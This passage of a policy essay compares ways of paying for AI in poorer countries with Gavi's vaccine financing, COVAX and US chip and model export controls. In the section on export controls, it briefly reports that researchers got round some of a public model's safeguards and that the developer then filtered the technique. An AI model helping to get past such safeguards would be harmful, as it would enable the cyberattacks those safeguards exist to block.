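The team therefore combined two AI models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with the statistical calculation, giving the AI models more weight when their predictions of rain were likely to mean a true start to the rains. One week ahead, the combined forecast had about 15% less error than the farmer's best guess, on a standard measure of how well probabilities match events. The advantage shrank at longer range but lasted to four weeks ahead. The forecasts gave odds rather than a single date because a farmer with no savings may refuse a 30% risk of losing the crop, while one whose brother has a job in town may accept it.

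In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent these forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. That year the monsoon reached the south early, which led many people to expect early rain everywhere, but it then stalled for almost three weeks, a pause the forecasts had predicted.

Such a forecast is close to a public good, because one farmer's use of it leaves no less for others and farmers pass it on. In the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, describes sharing his messages with others nearby. Suppose a season's forecasts cost $4 million and are worth $1 to each of the 38 million farmers. A company that charged $1 would need four million buyers to cover its costs, but a single buyer could inform a village. The government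 would spend about 11 cents a farmer and would not need to collect payment.

How much farmers gained is less certain. In the ministry's phone surveys of farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% said they had changed planting decisions, according to Agri Times' *Government Pilots AI-Based Local Monsoon Forecasting to Aid Kharif Sowing*, but the surveys had no comparison group. A randomised trial gives better evidence that forecasts change behaviour. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues assigned 250 Indian villages to receive an early forecast, insurance or neither, and farmers with the forecast changed what they did in several ways. An earlier version, *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, reports that farmers who got worse news than they expected planted much less land and spent less on some supplies. Neither abstract describes the forecast as AI, so the trial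 shows the value of accurate early forecasts in general.

The economist Michael Kremer estimates that such programmes probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. He co-directs the Chicago initiative and the figure is a projection, but even a tenth of it would be an excellent return.

India has since expanded the service. In May 2026 its weather office launched its own AI system, which issues forecasts every Wednesday for 3,196 local areas in 15 states and one territory, up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). A few weeks later the monsoon arrived about five days outside the office's four-day margin of error (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). That error was in the national forecast of the season's start, so it is weak evidence about the local forecasts.

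Neither AI model is frontier AI, and both are small enough to run on a desktop computer. India also had things that money could not quickly buy, including more than a century of rainfall records and a ministry with millions of farmers' phone numbers. Google and the European centre, which 35 countries support, had already paid for the training, so Indian taxpayers only had to pay for testing the models, adapting them and sending the messages, which cost less.

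### Which uses resemble a private tap?

Most of what people do with a chatbot benefits the person who asks. A student gets help with an essay, a shopkeeper drafts a letter to a supplier, and a software company finishes its product sooner. The provider can charge for these uses, and users have good reason to pay. Some users in poorer countries cannot afford to, which may justify help on grounds of fairness, but these uses lack the benefit to neighbours that justified subsidising sewers.

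Frontier AI also has some features of a natural monopoly, because training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. But several companies compete, and a customer can switch chatbots in minutes, whereas a household can rarely switch water companies. The risk of overcharging is therefore smaller for now than it was with water, though it would grow if fewer companies competed.

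AI in public services benefits the people who use it, as a tap does, and can also benefit others, as a sewer does. A ministry's text-message line for rural nurses helps one patient at a time, and the ministry could in principle charge for it. If it leads a nurse to recognise measles early, it also protects children who never visit the clinic. Whether the line deserves public money depends on how well it works, and there is little evidence on that. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Health ministries know roughly what it costs to gain a year of healthy life by buying chlorine, but they do not know this for most medical uses of AI.

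## Affordability: tiered prices, pooled purchasing and advance commitments

For two decades, most poorer countries could not afford the vaccines against hepatitis B and Hib, even when their health ministries knew how valuable the vaccines were. Donors responded by building a purchasing system that has become a model for proposals to share computing power.

### Two vaccines that came late

Many people catch the hepatitis B virus at birth or in early childhood, and it can cause liver cancer decades later. American regulators approved a vaccine in 1981. The bacterium Hib (*Haemophilus influenzae* type b) causes pneumonia and meningitis in small children. American infants began to get a vaccine against it in about 1990, and the disease nearly disappeared from the country within a few years.

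The first hepatitis B vaccine cost around $100 for a full course, while the older childhood vaccines together cost about a dollar a child. Competition from Asian manufacturers later brought the price down to about a dollar a dose. Even that was expensive for the poorest governments, and manufacturers had little reason to build factories for customers who might never order. In 2000 most infants in poorer countries still did not get the hepatitis B vaccine.

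The hepatitis B and Hib vaccines were among the first Gavi paid for. Manufacturers combined them with DTP in a five-in-one injection that clinics could give at existing visits. In 2014 South Sudan became the last of the 73 countries then on Gavi's list to introduce the combined vaccine, 33 years after the hepatitis B vaccine was approved.

### How UNICEF and Gavi buy vaccines

Pooled purchasing means that several countries buy together to get lower prices and steadier supply. UNICEF has organised such purchasing for more than six decades, according to *The America First Global Health Strategy and Pooled Procurement* (2026), a review by the American health research organisation KFF. UNICEF spent $3 billion on health products in 2024, most of it Gavi's money for vaccines.

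A country qualifies for Gavi's support if its income per person, averaged over three years, is below about $1,800. This includes low-income countries and the poorest of the lower-middle-income ones. KFF counts 54 countries that qualify and 19 that used to. Eligible governments choose from vaccines against 20 diseases. UNICEF adds up the doses they all expect to need and invites bids from manufacturers whose vaccines the WHO has approved for quality. It then signs contracts, usually with more than one manufacturer, and ships the doses.

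Large, predictable orders lower vaccine prices because a factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full. The cost of protecting a child with the five-in-one, pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines fell from $20.01 in 2015 to $15.90 in 2018, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *World leaders make historic commitments to provide equal access to vaccines* (2020).

Governments that get vaccines through Gavi pay part of the cost, and their share grows as they get richer. Madan Keller, Bonnifield and colleagues (2025), in *How Gavi 6.0 Can Take a Bigger Leap*, describe how the poorest countries pay a flat 20 cents a dose, while countries about to lose support pay nearly the full cost. Suppose a country gives a million babies a year three doses each of a vaccine that costs $2 a dose. At 20 cents a dose, the government pays $600,000 a year and Gavi pays $5.4 million. Once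 support ends, the government pays the whole $6 million.

Tiered pricing means charging poorer countries less than richer ones for the same product. In 2019 Gavi paid $2.90 for a dose of pneumococcal vaccine, lower-income countries in the Americas paid $12 or more, and the US government paid $137. A company that has recovered its research costs in rich countries gains from any sale above the cost of making one more dose, as long as the cheaper doses are not resold in richer countries. Such resale is rare for vaccines, because governments buy most doses and the doses spoil without refrigeration. Companies worry more that rich countries will see the low price and demand it too.

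Countries just above Gavi's income limit suffer most from this arrangement. The Access Campaign of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières found that Pfizer and GSK charged Gavi about $9 to vaccinate a child against pneumococcus, but charged some middle-income countries outside Gavi as much as $80.

### The pneumococcal commitment

Pneumococcus is another bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the WHO estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been available to American children since 2000, and versions that covered the strains common in poorer countries were in late-stage trials. The remaining problem was getting manufacturers to build enough factory capacity.

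Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments* why vaccine companies would build too little capacity. A vaccine factory is expensive, but once it is built, the company will sell at any price above the running cost. Buyers know this and can push the price down after the company has paid for the factory. A company that expects this builds a small factory or none.

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to subsidise purchases of a product at an agreed price, made before the product exists or before anyone produces it at scale. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to one for pneumococcal vaccine, which opened in 2009. According to Gavi's *How it works*, each company that signed up agreed to supply a share of the target of 200 million doses a year, for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received the same share of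 the $1.5 billion, which Gavi paid as an extra $3.50 on each dose until the company's share ran out.

| | A company supplying 50 million doses a year | A company supplying 30 million doses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the 200 million target | 25% | 15% |
| Share of the fund | $375 million | $225 million |
| Doses that earn the extra $3.50 | 107 million | 64 million |
| Doses over ten years | 500 million | 300 million |
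| Ordinary sales at $3.50 | $1,750 million | $1,050 million |
| Total income | $2,125 million | $1,275 million |
| Average per dose | $4.25 | $4.25 |

The second column matches what Pfizer and GSK each agreed to in 2010. At full output, a company would collect its whole subsidy in a little over two years, when it most needed to recover the cost of the factory. It would then have to keep supplying vaccine at the lower price for nearly eight more years.

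Linking the subsidy to promised supply was important because a company had to promise more vaccine to get more of the money. If donors had simply added $3.50 to every dose, a single company with a small factory could eventually have collected the entire fund.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and yearly deliveries exceeded 160 million doses, enough for over 50 million children. By 2018, nearly half the children in Gavi countries were getting the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Coverage would have been higher if India had joined before 2017. Kremer and colleagues estimate that more than 150 million children were immunised and 700,000 lives saved. At the programme's initial prices, saving a year of healthy life cost about $83, slightly more than with water treatment.

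None of that proves that the commitment was responsible, since Gavi might have bought the vaccine anyway. Kremer and colleagues therefore compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over much the same years without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But this compares only two vaccines, and production problems at a single manufacturer can slow a rollout for years. All three economists helped to design the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews, called for further checks on how robust the estimates are.

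### Were the companies overpaid?

The MSF Access Campaign's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) criticizes the AMC for pneumococcal vaccines, which paid Pfizer and GSK $1.238 billion, or 82% of its fund. They remained the only two suppliers for a decade, and their price fell by only about 15%. The Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country to qualify, got $75 million in 2020. The contracts did not require the companies to share the technology with other manufacturers. Supply also fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, because the companies built only enough capacity to meet their contracts, which Gavi had based on low forecasts. The campaign estimates that 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine as a result.

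An earlier critic, Donald Light, estimated that a dose could cost as little as $1.25 to make. At that price, according to *Commercialising neglected diseases the wrong way*, the fund could reach 1.2 billion children rather than 300 million. This calculation assumes one dose per child, but the vaccine takes three, so the higher figure should be 400 million. It also assumes that factories could produce 1.2 billion doses at cost, but the purpose of the fund was to get factories built.

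Kremer and colleagues reply that donors should base their offer on the lowest price at which a company would agree to take part, not on the manufacturing cost. Nobody outside the company knows that price. Donors waste some money if they offer slightly too much, but if they offer slightly too little, the company may refuse and children die. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal.

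The 4% figure assumes donors would have spent the savings on other treatments that only just pass the WHO's test for high value, which allows a year of healthy life to cost as much as a country's yearly income per person. If the savings had gone to something as cheap as chlorine, donors could have justified a much greater risk. Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less, because both stayed when the price dropped to $2.90.

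The companies probably got more than they needed, but the full $1.5 billion comes to about $2,100 for each life the vaccine saved, so the overpayment was small next to the benefit. The shortages and the lack of competition did more harm. In June 2020 a new competitor, the Serum Institute, agreed to sell the vaccine for $2 a dose, 43% below the original price (Gavi, 2020). That was a larger cut than ten years of bargaining with two sellers had achieved.

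### When donors leave

An advance commitment binds a company by contract, but donors' ordinary pledges to Gavi last five years at most, and governments can decline to renew them. In 2020, Health Policy Watch reported pledges of $8.8 billion against a goal of $7.4 billion. In June 2025 Gavi asked for $11.9 billion for 2026–2030 and raised a little over $9 billion, about $2.5 billion short, according to Madan Keller and colleagues. The Trump administration cancelled the $1.58 billion that the Biden administration had promised. Britain, the largest donor over Gavi's history, was cutting its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income.

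The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, said the United States was stopping its contribution because Gavi ignored vaccine safety, but gave no evidence. He objected to thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that many studies have found to be safe. The administration released $600 million that Congress had already approved in July 2026, after Gavi promised to work towards mercury-free vaccines, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. The administration also cut the WHO off from Gavi's funding, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (2026). Further American money depends on officials approving Gavi's performance and reforms. The $600 million covers at most a quarter of the shortfall, and part of it was for 2025.

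Gavi has so far kept delivering vaccines. In *The Gavi Leap has reached an inflection point*, its chief executive, Nishtar (2026), expects it to deliver more than a billion doses this year with a third fewer staff. Each country now has its own vaccine budget, whereas money used to go to whichever country applied first. Nishtar says these reforms have not delayed any country's immunisation programme. It is still unclear how the missing money will affect Gavi's work over the remaining four years, and she acknowledges that difficult measures are still to come.

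Gavi's payment rules also make poorer countries more vulnerable to a donor's exit than they need to be. Because Gavi subsidises each vaccine separately, a government that pays the full price of any one of them gives up a subsidy. So it pays a little towards all of them, and a cut in aid threatens the measles vaccine as much as the newest and least valuable one. In *A New Compact for Financing Health Services*, Morton, Briones and colleagues (2024) propose that governments pay in full for the vaccines that save the most lives per dollar, and that donors pay for the next most cost-effective ones. If the donors left, the country would then lose the vaccines that save fewer lives per dollar.

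### What AI costs

A basic chatbot is free to anyone who can get online, so for light use AI has no price to lower. Low-income countries nevertheless have very few users, as the traffic figures show, which suggests that price is not the main obstacle at that level. A paid plan is different. The standard subscription to ChatGPT has cost $20 a month in the United States since 2023, and in August 2025 OpenAI began to sell a more limited plan in India for 399 rupees, a little under $5. The World Bank's income thresholds show what the two prices mean to a person on an average income:

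| A person with the average income of a country at the top of | $20 a month | $5 a month |
|---|---|---|
| the low-income group ($1,175 a year) | 20% of income | 5% |
| the lower-middle-income group ($4,635) | 5% | 1.3% |
| the upper-middle-income group ($14,375) | 1.7% | 0.4% |

Most countries in each group are poorer than this, so their people would pay a larger share of their income. The Indian plan is a form of tiered pricing, and in November 2025 OpenAI went further by offering Indians a free year of it. No alliance negotiated that offer, and OpenAI can end it whenever it likes, whereas Pfizer and GSK had to hold their price for ten years.

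A ministry that uses an API pays by the token, a fragment of text about three quarters of a word long. In mid-2025 OpenAI's smallest current model cost 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written. Anthropic's most expensive model cost $15 and $75. Suppose a text-message line for nurses handles 12 million questions a year. For each question the model reads 1,500 tokens, mostly a page of treatment guidelines, and writes 100, which fill about three text messages. The small model would cost about $2,300 a year and the large one $360,000. At a cent per text message, with one for each question and three for each answer, the messages would cost another $480,000.

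A modest service on a small model costs almost nothing, and even the best model may cost less than the phone network. The $360,000 gap between the two models still matters to a poor ministry, because that money would buy a full course of pneumococcal vaccine for 60,000 children. Harder tasks also quickly raise the bill. Providers charge for the text that some models generate while reasoning before they answer, and an AI agent that works for hours can use thousands of times as many tokens as a single reply.

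Governments that want their own data centres or models need far more money and have little room to borrow. *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) points out that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policies poorly. It recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses use existing AI.

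### A Gavi for computing power?

Several groups want to copy Gavi for AI, and the UN Secretary-General has proposed a global fund. The most direct copy is *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio. It proposes a fund financed by multi-year pledges from governments, technology companies and charities, with countries contributing more as they grew richer. The fund could sell "compute bonds", modelled on a Gavi scheme that raises money from investors at once and repays them from donors' later pledges. Regional centres would provide computing power and training.

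Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, studied nine international funds, including Gavi, for rules that an AI fund might adopt. They suggest that no donor should hold more than 20% of the votes, that donors should pledge for three to five years at a time, and that the fund should keep a year's spending in reserve. For Gavi, that reserve would be about $2.4 billion under its planned budget, enough to cover nearly all of the 2025 shortfall, but only once. They describe their framework as untested, since no research yet compares ways of paying for AI in poorer countries.

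Much of what makes pooled purchasing work for vaccines is missing in AI. A child who has had three doses stays protected even if Gavi closes, but an AI nurse line stops working when the payments stop. The number of births limits how many vaccine doses a country can use. Nothing similar limits the use of AI, so a fund that paid part of the cost of every query could not predict its bill. It would need a fixed budget for each country, as Gavi now has.

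The speed of change in AI is a harder problem. A ten-year price guarantee helped buyers of pneumococcal vaccine because the vaccine stayed useful and its price fell slowly. Velasco and colleagues note that the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a long contract for a named model would soon leave countries paying a high price for an old product. An alliance could instead buy to a standard, such as a minimum score on medical questions in Swahili, and invite new bids every year. Under the pneumococcal commitment, an independent committee similarly checked each vaccine against a written specification.

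Buying chips would not avoid the problem, since chips, unlike water pipes, become outdated well before a long loan is repaid. Suppose an alliance buys $100 million of chips with 15-year bonds at 4%. It owes about $9 million a year. If the chips are worth replacing after five years, donors still owe $90 million for chips that few people want to use.

The number of sellers depends on the model. Only a few companies sell the best closed models, as was the case for pneumococcal vaccine. An AI alliance would bargain with them from a weaker position than Gavi, which helps to vaccinate more than half the world's children, because poorer countries spend too little on AI for a company to miss the revenue. Pooled purchasing looks most promising for open-weight models, where an alliance could get dozens of hosting companies to compete for a large order, much as in the vaccine market after the Serum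 Institute entered it. Tiered prices would be harder to protect than they are for vaccines, since someone with cheap API access in one country can resell it in another within seconds. Sellers would probably limit the discount to ministries, hospitals and schools.

An advance commitment might suit AI better than a shared stock of computing power. Kremer and colleagues suggest using advance commitments beyond health, for example for farming problems specific to poorer countries. Donors could promise a payment for each consultation through a nurse line in Hausa or Amharic, provided a trial had shown that the service improved results for patients. Donors would owe nothing if no service passed, so companies would carry the risk of failure. A small payment from each ministry would show whether nurses wanted the service. The specification would be difficult to write, because companies with a product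 nearly ready would lobby for terms that favoured it.

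## Priority under scarcity: COVAX and restrictions on AI exports

In November 2020 Bangladesh agreed to buy 30 million doses of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine from the Serum Institute of India, but only seven million arrived. In March 2021, with infections rising sharply at home, India stopped almost all vaccine exports, though it never announced a formal ban. In April Bangladesh had to stop giving first doses. It had a contract and the money to pay, but it ran short because the factory was in another country, whose government put its own people first.

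Priority under scarcity means the order in which buyers get a product when there is not enough for everyone. Subsidies and low prices help buyers who cannot pay, but they do little for those at the back of the queue. Suppose a factory can make 10 million doses a month, and rich countries order 60 million before it opens. A poorer country that orders later, with a donor's money, waits six months for its first dose. Paying more would not help unless the factory broke an earlier contract. The money would have helped far more at the start, when it could have bought an early place or a second production line.

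### A queue for everyone

Gavi, the WHO and CEPI (a coalition that pays for vaccine development) set up COVAX in 2020 to share out Covid-19 vaccines more evenly. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 lower-income economies through an advance market commitment. COVAX would back many candidate vaccines at once and give every member a claim on whichever ones worked, so members would not have to bet on a single candidate that might fail. Members would get doses in proportion to their population until each had enough for 20% of its people, roughly its health workers and its oldest and sickest. The goal was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, with at least 1.3 billion for the 92 poorer members.

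The plan could not stop rich members from also buying directly from manufacturers, and most did. By early 2021 high-income countries, with 16% of the world's people, had ordered at least 4.2 billion doses and secured at least 70% of the doses of five leading vaccines due that year. These governments had some justification, since nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would work, and their money had paid for much of the research and many of the factories. But COVAX was competing for the same doses with far less money. By the end of 2020 it had raised $2.4 billion for the 92 countries, while the United States alone had committed more than $10 billion to its own programme.

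COVAX also depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute, which was cheap and had large capacity. The first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. India halted exports a month later and did not resume them until November. In May, UNICEF expected COVAX to be 190 million doses short by the end of June. By early September, COVAX had delivered only about 240 million doses, and it cut its forecast for the year to 1.4 billion.

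Donations from rich countries and new contracts then came quickly. COVAX had delivered a little over 900 million doses by the end of December, less than half its goal, and the billionth reached Rwanda on 15 January 2022. Published totals for 2021 differ partly because about three quarters of the first billion doses arrived in the four months after early September, so a count that stops in mid-December is far lower than one that runs to mid-January. Some totals also leave out the countries that paid for their own doses. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies, about what it had promised for 2021.

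### What the wait cost

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many lives the missing doses would have saved. They fitted a model of how the virus spreads to the deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. Because many poorer countries do not register every death, the main estimates use excess deaths, the number above what is expected in a normal year. They then reran the model without vaccines, and again with each lagging country's rollout scaled up to just meet either COVAX's 20% target or the WHO's goal of vaccinating 40% of people in every country by the end of 2021.

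| By 8 December 2021 | High-income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fully vaccinated | 69% | 50% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Deaths averted per 10,000 people | 66 | 37 | 22 | 2.7 |
| Further deaths averted if COVAX's target had been met | – | – | 76,000 | 82,000 |
| Further deaths averted if the WHO's target had been met | 20 | 51,000 | 348,000 | 200,000 |

Vaccines prevented an estimated 19.8 million deaths worldwide that year. Meeting COVAX's target of 20% coverage would have prevented about 157,000 more, an increase of less than 1%, and meeting the WHO's target of 40% would have prevented about 599,000 more. In low-income countries, though, meeting COVAX's target would have increased the number of deaths prevented by 45%, and meeting the WHO's would have more than doubled it.

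The figures for low-income countries are the least certain. The model estimates that vaccines saved about 20,000 lives there based on official Covid-19 deaths, and 180,000 based on excess deaths. It may overstate the lives that more vaccine would have saved, because it assumes the virus would have spread just as readily, though governments might have reopened sooner. It may also understate them, because it scales up each country's actual rollout rather than starting it earlier, when more people were still unprotected. The WHO and Gavi, which had a stake in the answer, were among the funders.

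Moving some doses from rich to low-income countries would probably have saved lives, though the study did not test this directly. On average, every 10,000 first or second doses averted 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones. High-income countries have older populations and had better vaccines, and many used vaccination to lift restrictions. But these averages don't show how many deaths an extra dose would have averted. The rates imply that rich countries had given about 1.7 billion doses to 1.2 billion people, and low-income countries 69 million doses to 665 million. By late 2021 an extra dose in a rich country often went to a healthy young adult, while one in a low-income country could still have gone to an unprotected nurse or older person.

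### Failure, or late money?

COVAX's critics can point out that it missed its 20% coverage target and that coverage in low-income countries was 3.6% a year after the first vaccinations. They can also argue that the target was too low. *COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that earlier research put the minimum coverage for controlling the virus at 40–50%, so COVAX would have fallen short even if it had met its target.

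COVAX's defenders reply that poorer countries had few other sources. By the end of June 2022 the WHO's African region had received 625 million doses, 66% of them from COVAX, according to the same study. That was only 40% of what the region needed to vaccinate 70% of its people. Over its lifetime COVAX supplied 74% of the doses that reached low-income countries, and the organisations behind it estimate that it averted at least 2.7 million deaths in its 92 poorer members. *COVID-19 Vaccines* argues that COVAX could have prevented hoarding by investing more in vaccine research earlier. It did not have the money to do so when manufacturers were selling priority access to the first doses.

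COVAX's staff probably did about as well as they could with funding that arrived late. But the design was at fault, because it relied on rich countries to wait their turn while their own citizens were dying. Gavi has since set aside up to $500 million that it can spend as soon as an outbreak begins, and in 2024 it used this fund to order 500,000 doses of mpox vaccine.

### Chips: from quotas to sales

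A country can be among the last to get AI for two reasons. Advanced chips are scarce, much as COVID-19 vaccines were, and a chip sent to Texas cannot also go to Kenya. Governments may also withhold finished models from foreigners, but for reasons other than scarcity, since a new user abroad does not use up a model.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, to slow its military use of AI. A year later it extended the requirement to about forty other countries, including Viet Nam and Kazakhstan, partly to stop resale to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Nearly all poorer countries fell in between, and most would have had a cap of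 about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. Low-income countries had nowhere near that many chips, but the cap would have mattered to India or Brazil, since the largest data centres already held 100,000 each.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. It promised a replacement, which the law firm Jenner & Block thought could be anything from worldwide licensing to a series of deals with individual countries (*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Policy then moved towards selling, and in July 2025 the president ordered a programme to promote exports of American chips, models and software as a package. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip a generation behind its best, in return for 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department eased its licensing rules to match in January 2026. By then, a lack of money and electricity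 probably limited most poorer countries' chip purchases far more than American quotas did.

### Eighteen days without the newest models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define which models it covers. The order leaves this to a classified test of the models' hacking abilities.

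A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted cyberdefenders, had fewer safeguards. On 12 June, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The ban covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for all users.

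The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Users in Lagos and Chicago had lost the same access, and both could still use older models or a competitor's. Fable 5 was three days old when access ended, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it, and the direct harm abroad was small. Losing a model that a public service relied on would do more harm. A nurse line that receives 12 million questions a year would leave about 590,000 unanswered in 18 days, unless the ministry could switch to another model quickly.

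Access to Mythos 5 depended on nationality. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use it again. Four days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still talking to officials about access for its foreign partners.

Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. It said the directive did not specify the security concern. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check it. The company also trained a new filter to block the reported technique. It promised to give the government earlier access to its future models and a share of its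 compute, and to provide staff to work with official testers.

The rules governing such releases are not public. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August. Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most outside the United States, because another country's cybersecurity agency may want to test a model before criminals can use it. The executive order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the treatment of Anthropic made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. He points out that OpenAI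 limited its next model at the government's request two weeks after the ban.

### Who got in early

| Model, 2026 | First users | Later access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, from June |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Everyone, with safeguards | Withdrawn 12 June, back 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | A small vetted group | Withdrawn 12 June, back for some American organisations 26 June |
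| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI), 26 June | A small group whose names OpenAI gave the government | Cleared for general release 8 July |

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gives organisations that maintain important software time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic did not name the countries in the programme's June expansion, but The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand*, citing the *Financial Times*, listed Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, eight countries in western Europe, and India. India is the only poorer country on the list, and none of the countries are in Africa or Latin America. This resembles the vaccine queue, though the delays were shorter. GPT-5.6 went from its first users to clearance for everyone in 12 days, while many low-income countries waited more than a year for enough vaccine.

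### Is there a good reason to withhold a model?

The security case for restricting AI exports begins with the claim that the best models give attackers real help. For cyberattacks, the evidence is strong. According to FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks on its own, work that takes professionals days. For biological weapons, the public evidence is weaker because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make such weapons, though it had not shown that it would.

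Withholding a model also makes sense only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests are right, the ban on Fable 5 looks weak by that standard. The case for restricting Mythos 5 is much stronger, because Anthropic rates it above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

The delay must then give defenders time they can use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and fixing them had become the slowest step. A head start of several months is therefore valuable, but Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also notes that a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over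 who uses them.

Using nationality to decide who is dangerous is the hardest step to defend. A ban on foreigners blocks a security engineer at a Kenyan bank but not an American criminal, and hackers working for a hostile state can probably borrow or steal an American account. Vetting each organisation, as Glasswing does, serves the restriction's purpose much better.

Poorer countries also need these tools for defence. In July 2024 criminals attacked a technology company that served small banks across rural India, disrupting payments at nearly 300 institutions and leaving customers unable to withdraw cash. FinDev Gateway, a website about financial services for poor people, expects models like Mythos to put developing countries further behind, because many lack even a national strategy for cybersecurity in finance. In South Africa, the technology news site MyBroadband reported that most firms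 had no early access to Mythos. It quoted an executive who feared a wider gap between organisations that could test their systems with such a model and those that could not. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, warned in June that such models could destroy the financial system (Stan, 2026, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*).

Some of the protection still reaches poorer countries. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a bank in Malawi can install the same update, so repairs to widely used software are close to a public good. Anthropic says most of the organisations it added in June provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. But a small bank's own programs don't get this kind of check, and neither does software from a local supplier like the one in India. Some machines are also too old to receive updates.

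Supervised access offers a middle way. Fable 5 was an example, because everyone got the model while filters blocked the riskiest uses. Anthropic reported that the filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though some of those requests were harmless. In a poorer country, one vetted body, such as the national cyber-response team or the operator of the payment system, could use the unfiltered version to scan the software that all the banks share, so each small bank would not need approval. Glasswing's partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements, which an underfunded agency might fail, so donors would have to pay for better security as well as for the model. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) similarly recommends that countries match their priorities to the maturity of their cyber defences.

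### When the supplier is another state

India halted vaccine exports and the United States banned Fable 5 for the sake of their own security, not to punish Bangladesh or put pressure on anyone abroad, though foreigners suffered some of the consequences. A government could also cut off access, or threaten to, in order to win a vote at the UN or a mining contract. Using AI exports for political ends is already a respectable idea in Washington. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to treat its export programme as economic statecraft, meaning the use of trade for foreign policy goals, rather than approve deals that companies would make anyway. That can mean attractive offers as well as threats, but a country that accepts a generous offer has more to lose if the exporter later withdraws it.

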